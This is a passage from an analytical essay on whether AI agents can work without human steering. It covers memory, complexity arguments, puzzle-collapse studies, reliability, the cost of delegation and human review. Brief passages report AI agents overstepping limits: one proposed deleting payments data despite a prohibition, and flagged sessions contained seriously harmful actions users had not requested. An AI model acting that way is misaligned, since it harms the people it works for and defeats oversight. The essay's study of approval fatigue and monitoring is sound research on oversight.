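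Whether iteration improves the work depends on what each round adds. An agent that runs a test learns about its own work and can repair it without changing its goal, whereas a new requirement can invalidate decisions the agent has already made. The clarification experiments show that late information is still better than none, but an agent should ask questions before building anything that depends on the answers.

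### Corrections that do not last

An employee has to learn the store-credit rule only once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that a model that doesn't retain corrections must be steered again each time. If the shop had 40 unwritten rules and each one mattered 25 times a year, an agent that forgot every correction would need 1,000 a year, compared with 40 for an employee. The agent could be excellent at every job and still need constant supervision.

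One reply is that the model doesn't have to learn, because the harness can save corrections in writing or include earlier conversations in the text the model receives. Zhang and colleagues see a persistent workspace and reusable skills as the way to carry experience from one task to the next. The workspace keeps files and logs, and a skill is a procedure that can include checks and ways to recover from errors. After its first disputed refund, the agent could save a procedure for searching the chat for a promise, checking the amount against its limit, and asking the owner about anything larger. But Zhang and colleagues concede that agents' memory often still depends on temporary context.

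Written memory works only if the agent recognises that a correction applies beyond the current job, saves it, finds it again and follows it. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction, and another agent proposed deleting payments data even though the prohibition was still in its text. Saved rules can also go out of date. If the shop starts refunding customers' cards, an agent that remembers the old policy may confidently issue store credit, whereas one with no memory might ask first.

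*Agentic AI's Selectivity, Memory and Systemic Limits* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) summarises recent evidence on these problems. Hetzscholdt credits the text to Claude, so its account of other people's research needs some caution. It describes LongMemEval-V2, a May 2026 benchmark that tests whether agents can use records of past work to learn an organisation's workflows and recurring traps. Without the records, leading models answered at most about 14% of the questions. The best memory method was slow but reached 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the best system that simply retrieved relevant passages. The overview also cites STALE, another 2026 benchmark, as evidence that agents now find it harder to revise outdated beliefs than to recall facts.

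These results show that agents can retain much of what they need without any change to the model, so Patel's premise doesn't hold for every system. But even the best method got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so long histories and written notes are not yet enough. Answering questions about past work is also only indirect evidence that an agent would need fewer corrections in its next job.

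### How much of the input the task requires

A competent new employee would also need the owner to explain the private facts, react to a draft and authorise exceptions, so the task itself requires that much human input. An agent needs more when it asks for things it could have looked up, mishandles the answers, or forgets them by the next day.

The experiments roughly indicate how much of the loss is due to the agent rather than the instruction. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 failed to recover about two fifths of the performance it lost to missing details, even with a well-informed user available. The agents probably also caused most of the 33% loss in split conversations, since they had received every fact by the end. People given the same instructions might also have done worse, but these studies compared the agents only with agents given a full brief.

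Preferences that people discover only when they see a draft are harder to measure. The simulated users in the clarification experiments had the full specification from the start, so they never had to find out what they wanted. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, changed requirements accounted for only 5% of interruptions, which suggests that changes of mind cause little of the steering in programming. Such changes may matter more for a board report, where tests can't show whether the result is good.

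For well-documented software work, agents seem to need little human input. Claude Sonnet 4 needed only about four questions per problem to recover most of its performance, and an agent with a dependable memory wouldn't have to ask them again. But if the owner has set a refund limit of 100 euros, the agent will still need her approval to refund 150, however capable it becomes.

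## Whether the limit is a categorical barrier or an engineering gap

AlgoCademy's "categorical barrier" would be a limit that nobody could raise, unlike the 100-euro limit on refunds, which the shop owner set herself and could raise tomorrow. A categorical limit on what agents can do alone would have to remain even with larger models and better training, harnesses and verifiers. It would also have to be one that people don't share. If people can't do a task either, human steering won't help, so that task can't be the reason agents need more help than a human employee.

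Many real limits don't meet this definition. A language model can't get today's exchange rate from its training data, but it can look the rate up if its harness gives it web access. Nobody can write a program that decides, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, but human programmers face this limit as much as agents do.

### The argument from bounded computation

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) make the most ambitious case that the limit is a categorical barrier. They argue from computational complexity, the study of how the number of operations needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

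Their first premise is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for an input of a given length, whatever the input means. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers and compares every token with every other, so an input of N tokens takes on the order of N² · d operations. On their system, the small model Llama 3.2 3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an equation.

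Sikka and Sikka then point out that some tasks need more operations than this. Listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n takes on the order of n^k operations, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes on the order of n³. To generalize, they cite the time-hierarchy theorem, proved by Hartmanis and Stearns in 1965, which shows that if the time allowed grows fast enough, a computer can solve some problems that it could not solve in less. They conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident.

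As a corollary, they argue that an agent can't reliably verify another agent's work when doing so exceeds the same bound. If they are right, adding AI reviewers won't help with such tasks.

### What more tokens and programs add

The bound on computation applies to each token, but an agent writes thousands of tokens and gets a new round of computation for each one. Two tokens can form eight strings of length three, and a model can write them all out. A longer list takes more tokens to write, so the model also gets more computation. The number of strings of length k that n tokens can form is n^k, and calculating it doesn't require listing them, though Sikka and Sikka claim that a model can't work it out. For two tokens and a length of 20, doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576.

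The time-hierarchy theorem is also too weak to establish a categorical barrier. It guarantees that some problems require more time, but not that a particular task is one of them. Mathematicians have known since 1969, for example, that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in fewer than n³ operations. The theorem also concerns how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large, so it doesn't rule out solving small cases. Multiplying two 10-by-10 matrices by the school method takes 1,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the 109 billion operations that Llama performs on one short prompt.

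Stricter results exist on what a model can do in a single pass. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that send their input through a fixed number of layers, so they can do a great deal in parallel but only a fixed number of stages in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer that must answer at once therefore cannot solve some simple problems, such as deciding whether a network of one-way streets connects two points. If the model can write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, it can use them as a memory of what it has worked out so far. The table combines their results with those in a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The exact results depend on technical assumptions, such as how precisely the model stores numbers.

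| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what circuits of fixed depth can compute |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, such as a turnstile or a vending machine |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
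| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

Multiplying matrices takes polynomial time, so a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can do it, contrary to Sikka and Sikka's theorem. In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each new token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the current position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) has a similar result for circuits, in which the number of tokens needed grows with the number of gates.

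These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Haotian Ye, who helped prove a related result, makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Their work therefore refutes a supposed proof that agents must fail, but gives little reason to expect them to succeed.

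Sikka and Sikka "intuitively" don't believe that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, escape the limit. One of their reasons is that each token still gets the same bounded computation, while a single step of the task may need more. But a model can often divide a large step into smaller ones, which is how the Turing-machine proofs work. Their other reason is that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks. This is a serious practical limit for a model that must write out every operation, but an agent can write a short program and have a computer run it.

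### Twenty cities

Sikka and Sikka illustrate their corollary with the travelling-salesman problem. Suppose an agent plans a trip through several cities and claims to have found the shortest route. They argue that, without precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations, a verifier would have to compare this route with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes for n cities. For 20 cities, that is about 6 × 10^16 routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would take almost two years.

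The Held-Karp algorithm, published in 1962, finds the exact answer with far less work. Suppose a driver has visited Paris, Lyon and Milan and is now in Rome. The best way to complete the trip doesn't depend on the order in which she visited the first three cities, so the algorithm keeps only the shortest order and discards the rest. It repeats this for every combination of visited cities and current city. There are about 21 million combinations (20 × 2^20), with at most 20 options to consider for each, so the total is about n² × 2^n, or 4 × 10^8 operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. An agent can write this program, run it, and compare the result with the claimed route.

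With 60 cities, Held-Karp would take about 4 × 10^21 operations, which is impractical too. But a person would also need software to confirm that a 60-city route is the shortest, and the agent could run the same software. Most users don't need that proof. To deliver parcels to 20 addresses, the web-shop owner needs a reasonably short route that includes every address, and she can check that in a minute.

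Sikka and Sikka concede that their results concern individual models, and that several models together can "obviously achieve higher abilities". They mention ongoing work on composite systems and combining models with more rigorous methods. An agent with a harness, a terminal and a separate reviewer is a composite system, so the concession undermines their claim that the theorem covers agents. They are still right to warn against trusting a model's immediate answer to a problem that needs a long calculation.

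### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Other arguments start from the limits of what any algorithm can compute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that no current architecture, scale or training method can eliminate hallucination. One reason it gives is that some problems have no algorithm that solves every case. It also argues that a second model can't remove all of the first model's errors, because the same limit applies to both.

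*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) criticises an earlier proof of this kind, which constructs an imaginary world where the right answer differs from whatever the model outputs. In the proof, the model makes infinitely many errors, but real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so only finitely many are possible. A model can also answer "I don't know", which differs from the right answer but isn't a mistake in the usual sense.

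According to the same paper, models can still be expected to hallucinate in an open world, where they meet situations unlike those in their training. This is more relevant to agents, since a web shop can always get an order nobody foresaw. But people misjudge unfamiliar situations too, and none of these arguments shows that a person would handle the strange order correctly while every possible agent got it wrong.

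### Collapse on harder puzzles

Some researchers look for a barrier in how trained models behave as problems grow. Quanta Magazine reports that Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues tested models on compositional tasks, which require combining the answers to smaller problems. In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. It always solved logic puzzles about two houses with two attributes each, such as colour and owner. It solved 10% of the puzzles with four houses and four attributes, and none with five of each.

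Dziri's team also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples. The model then did very well on similar problems, but was right only 2% of the time when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. Dziri concluded that the model was imitating patterns without having learned the method. Binghui Peng and his colleagues later proved that transformers with several layers can't solve certain compositional problems. According to Peng, larger models can solve harder problems, but the problems become too hard again if they grow along with the models.

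Changing the method can shift such limits. Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland gave a model extra information about the position of each digit. After training on 20-digit numbers, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the change. People also lose track when they multiply long numbers in their heads, so they use paper or a calculator, and an agent can use a calculator too.

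In the best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

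On small puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. Near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method, so that they only had to carry it out, didn't improve their results.

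In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found that Apple had made a serious mistake by marking models as failing impossible River Crossing puzzles. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen also objected to making models write out every move. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, which he estimates at ten tokens each, or roughly 330,000 tokens in total, while Apple allowed 64,000. When he asked for a program that prints the moves instead, several models produced correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. But he ran only a few trials, and he acknowledges that most models had collapsed before nine disks, when the full solution would still have fitted within the limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short unnecessarily.

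In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the largest towers but defended their main result. On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, so the models failed long before they ran out of space. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Turning off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's output didn't prevent the collapse, and on the Tower of Hanoi the collapse came one disk earlier.

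An independent replication supports parts of both accounts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. It still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress. Yet the model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. Its worst results came with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution therefore didn't determine whether the model found it.

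In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. The models' accuracy also often collapsed, dropping by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The researchers argue that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests that it relies on rules of thumb.

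An abrupt drop is weak evidence for this, at least on the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model follows the right algorithm but gets one move in 1,000 wrong and never corrects its mistakes. It would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and under 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. A constant error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, whereas a constant error rate would produce the first mistake at about the same point in both.

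The puzzle results show that models have trouble carrying out long procedures in writing, but changing the harness can remove the problem. MAKER solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi with a small model by voting on one move at a time. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose because they wanted to test reasoning, and they compare this to a maths exam that bans software because the teacher already knows the answers. This is a fair way to study reasoning, but someone who gives an agent a job wants the result and will let it use a computer.

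But tools help more with some problems than others. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave an external memory to recurrent models, which process text in sequence and are designed differently from transformers. The models could then solve logic problems with 1,000 connected parts, far larger than the problems they were trained on. The same kind of memory helped much less with larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

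### The price of each nine

The failure of these arguments doesn't show that engineering will close the gap. The main evidence that it will is the growth of METR's time horizon, which is based on automatically scored tasks. Extending that trend to a board report assumes that the progress will carry over to work that programs can't check. Accuracy has also risen faster than reliability, so an agent that can do a job once may still be far from doing it every time.

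Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, has described this problem as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

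The table shows the effect of each additional nine of reliability, and how many test runs without a failure are needed to be 95% confident that a system has reached that level.

| Reliability | Failures in 10,000 jobs | Failures removed by the latest nine | Flawless test runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | – | About 30 |
| 99% | 100 | 900 | About 300 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90 | About 3,000 |
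| 99.99% | 1 | 9 | About 30,000 |

If each nine takes the same amount of work, each one prevents a tenth as many failures as the one before. But this can also support an optimistic forecast. Under the simple formula for error accumulation, each additional nine of accuracy per step allows tasks ten times as long, so adding nines at a steady rate would make the time horizon grow exponentially. METR's estimated doubling times imply a tenfold increase every 10 to 21 months, depending on where the trend line starts. Karpathy's argument is therefore about how long the work will take, not whether it is possible. In the same interview, he expected capable agents to take about a decade.

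The last column is a bigger problem for the engineering view. Automatic tests can run 3,000 times overnight. If an accountant has to spend an hour checking each result, checking 3,000 runs would take her about a year and a half of full-time work. Even if developers built an agent that prepared tax returns with 99.9% reliability, they might not be able to prove it.

The engineering view can become impossible to refute. If an agent fails, defenders of the view can always say that it lacked the right harness or that the next model will succeed. Some successes also depend on a harness that people prepared for one particular task, as in MAKER.

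### What the main critics and the laboratories claim

As of September 2025, Yann LeCun believed that only models that generate text one token at a time face a barrier. Even if he is right, a different kind of model could overcome it, so it wouldn't be a categorical barrier to autonomous agents.

The cognitive scientist Marcus predicted in *ai agents hype versus reality redux* (January 2025) that reliable general-purpose agents would probably not arrive this decade, "except in narrow use cases". He argued that developers can't build reliable agents until they solve hallucination. This too is a forecast about timing, since further research might solve hallucination. The forecast is also hard to score, because critics can call almost any success narrow. The port of Bun was far more ambitious than the scheduling feature Marcus was discussing, but it was still a single kind of task with an excellent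 test suite and an expert watching.

The laboratories expect engineering to close much of the gap, and have given dates. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned that it might completely fail to meet these goals. OpenAI said it met the intern goal on schedule, but this claim, like Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, is a company's assessment of its own progress and needs outside confirmation.

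LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy disagree less about principle than the word "barrier" suggests, because all three leave open that some future system could do the work alone. LeCun wants a new kind of model, Marcus wants a solution to hallucination, and Karpathy expects years of work on reliability.

### A gap that follows the cost of checking

A third view is that no barrier exists in principle, but agents will keep needing help wherever success is slow or difficult to check. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of which attempts succeeded, agents use tests to check whether a repair has worked, and developers need many graded runs to confirm each further gain in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%. Progress should therefore be fastest in software and mathematics, and slowest where judging success takes an expert's time or months of waiting.

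The research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits this view because the agents succeeded at the engineering but not at the science. Agents' higher recovery rate on software tasks with tests fits it too. Shojaee and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every step precisely may not be feasible outside structured problems such as their puzzles.

Better models can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that AI tools may be hallucinating less, but that plausible citations and confident wrong answers still get past users. Finding one false claim in a mostly correct summary requires careful reading. If people stop checking because the tools are usually right, perhaps nobody will collect the corrections that would improve them.

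There are good reasons to doubt that such a gap would last. Skills learned on checkable work may carry over to other work, as a programmer's habit of testing assumptions can help her plan a budget. Developers can also make work easier to check, and methods like FaithDetector's claim-by-claim review of agents' reports might also work for contracts or tax returns. Some checks can't be hurried, though. To find out whether payment by instalments will bring customers back next year, the web-shop owner has to wait whether a person or an agent designed the checkout, so this delay isn't a categorical barrier.

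The three views predict different things about future agents.

| View | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical barrier | Several generations of agents fail a kind of task that people with the same information and tools can do, whatever the harness or verifier | A new model, tool or check makes the failures disappear |
| Engineering gap | On fixed sets of tasks, corrections keep falling and repeated success keeps rising, in checkable and uncheckable work alike | Reliability stops improving for years despite continued investment |
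| Lasting gap where checks are expensive | Agents improve in software while judgment-heavy work stagnates, until someone finds a cheap way to check it | Agents become reliable at judgment-heavy work without better checks |

The evidence against a categorical barrier is already strong for the puzzles, where programs and voting eliminated the failures. Choosing between the other two views is harder, because few studies have given successive models the same hard-to-check work and had people grade it. The two research questions that Kirgis and colleagues used would suit such a test, but once the original papers are public, later models may have read the answers. Testing each new generation of agents would require fresh questions of similar difficulty and experts willing to grade the results.

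## What human review achieves and costs in real workflows

The owner of the web shop can decide whether to give an agent a job without knowing whether its limits will last. She has to compare the time the job would take her with the time she would need to check the agent's work and fix its mistakes. An agent that usually fails can still save her time if its failures are easy to spot, but if she misses one damaging error, repairing it may take more time than even a usually successful agent saves her.

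### When delegation pays

Suppose the job would take her H hours, checking the result takes C hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the result is wrong, she throws it away and does the whole job herself. Her expected time is then:

Time = C + (1 − p)H

If a person checks an agent's work and does the job herself when the agent fails, delegating saves her time on average whenever the agent's success rate is greater than C / H, where C is the time the check takes and H is the time the job would take her. If the job takes eight hours and the check takes one, the agent has to succeed more than 12.5% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, she spends an average of five hours instead of eight. At 35%, OpenAI's October estimate for research tasks of four to eight hours, she would spend an average of 6.2 hours.

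She could also send failed work back to the agent. If the attempts were independent, she would need 1/p checks on average, and the break-even point would again be C / H. But failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, so after two or three failed attempts she should probably do the job herself.

The formula leaves out the agent's fees and the time she spends writing instructions. It also assumes that her check catches every failure. Suppose it catches only a share d of them, and each failure she misses eventually costs L hours, for instance because she has to find and repay every customer the shop has overcharged. Then:

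Time = C + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L)

The table applies this to the eight-hour job, with a cost of 80 hours for each missed failure.

| Time to check | Failures caught | Success rate at which delegation starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | All | 12.5% |
| 4 hours | All | 50% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 84% |

Missed errors can therefore matter more than slow checking. A four-hour check that catches every failure makes delegation worthwhile at a lower agent success rate than a one-hour check that catches 80% of them. The quick check is better once the agent succeeds more than 79% of the time, because there are fewer failures to miss. If a missed failure lost her 800 hours instead of 80, the owner would need the thorough check even for an agent that succeeded 95% of the time. These comparisons also generously assume that she would make no mistakes doing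 the job herself.

### Where to place checkpoints

A checkpoint is a planned point at which work stops until a verifier, here a person, has examined it. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake means starting again from the last checkpoint. If the only check comes at the end, 37% of attempts pass, so the agent needs an average of 2.7 attempts, or 273 steps. With a check every 25 steps, each stretch passes 78% of the time, so the agent needs an average of about 129 steps and the person does an average of 5.1 reviews.

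| Steps between checks | Expected steps | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 273 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 165 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 129 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 111 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 101 | 101 |

The first few checkpoints save the most work. Checking after every step instead of every ten saves the agent about ten steps but requires the person to do 90 more reviews.

The best spacing between reviews depends on how much time they take. If every review takes equally long, checking every 25 steps saves time overall compared with a single check at the end only if a review takes less time than about 60 of the agent's steps. If review time is proportional to the work done since the last review, checking every 25 steps saves time for both the agent and the reviewer, who reads the equivalent of 129 steps instead of 273.

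The example assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never repairs its own mistakes, and that the reviewer catches every faulty stretch. The last assumption matters most. If each review missed 20% of the faulty stretches, about 26% of the accepted results would still be wrong with one check at the end, and 20% with a check every 25 steps. Extra checkpoints would therefore make up for only a little of what the reviewer misses.

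Evenly spaced checkpoints make sense only if all the steps are equally risky. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, almost half of the first mistakes were in reasoning or planning, so an early checkpoint on the plan can prevent a lot of wasted work. The owner can read a one-page plan for the card payment in a few minutes, before the agent has changed any code.

Starting again also works only if the agent's actions can be undone. If the agent emails the wrong invoice to 5,000 customers at step 40, a check at step 50 comes too late. A checkpoint belongs directly before any irreversible action, even if the previous checkpoint was only two steps earlier. Such checkpoints need not be frequent. Anthropic studied about a million actions by agents that use its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a job with 1,000 actions would need about eight reviews. The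 true share could be higher, because Claude made the estimate by looking at single actions, often without knowing what happened afterwards. The owner can reduce the number of irreversible actions, for example by having the harness copy the order database before the agent changes it.

### How well people review

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that almost always works, and even a motivated operator's attention fades within about half an hour. Operators also lose the skills they no longer practise, yet they have to take over in the unusual situations that demand the most skill.

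Controlled experiments confirm that adding a person to an AI system doesn't always improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

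The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One team in the sample used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

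If the same holds for agents, a reviewer adds most when she knows something the agent doesn't, such as what her customers expect. As agents improve, her corrections on other matters could start to make the work worse. The evidence for this is indirect, because all of the experiments predate today's agents and about 85% of the measurements came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either did alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded work that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

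### Approving without reading

Nearly all permission requests are harmless, which makes it hard for reviewers to stay attentive, much as it was for operators in Bainbridge's control rooms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop looking closely at what they approve. Claude Code made permission requests by default until August 2026.

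Users approved 97% of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate would be right if only 3% of the commands were bad, but Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous ones. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command that had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

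Anthropic's automated classifier, which checks each action before the harness carries it out, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and would have let through only six that they stopped. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the study to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The classifier's false alarms matter too, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, but does not report how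 many of those blocks were mistaken.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap. Many users had also found ways to avoid approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

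The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans contain more to disagree with than single commands and come up far less often, so people seem to review more actively when they face a few meaningful decisions rather than hundreds of trivial ones. This supports placing checkpoints at the plan stage and before the rare irreversible action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

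### Whether AI saves developers time

People can use the delegation formula to estimate when an agent should save time, but they can misjudge whether it has. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers working on mature projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

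The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). A manager who relied on the developers' impressions would have wrongly concluded that AI saved time. The measured time covered the whole task, including any time they spent instructing the AI and correcting its code.

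METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated that tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

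METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much more.

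### When review becomes the bottleneck

Once agents write code faster than people can read it, a company can let the work wait, hire more reviewers, or review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company where this happened. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that other developers can examine before it is merged into the software.

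The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company also gave them unlimited access to the tools, and the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

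Total pull requests more than tripled, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | 2.0 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

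The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Before the change, about 11 of every 100 pull requests received no human review. By the end, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 before the change, and about 99 of those 310 received no human review.

The quality of the software didn't visibly suffer. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed soon by a fix. These are crude measures, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss problems that develop slowly, such as code that nobody understands any more. But if human review had been catching many serious errors, removing so much of it should have had a visible effect. Either the automated reviewers caught those errors, the human reviewers had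 been catching few of them, or the damage will take longer to appear.

Adopting AI also raised output much less in older code repositories, by 12% compared with 44% in those created since 2022, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down developers working on mature projects.

Other evidence suggests the company wasn't unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but under 30% of those from people who operate fleets of agents. In early 2024, these people's work was already reviewed less often, about 50% of the time, so agents explain only part of the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests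 that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Reviewers now use AI too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. In the same survey, 39–46% had it draft comments that they then checked, and 13–23% let it comment by itself.

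### More code, few extra releases

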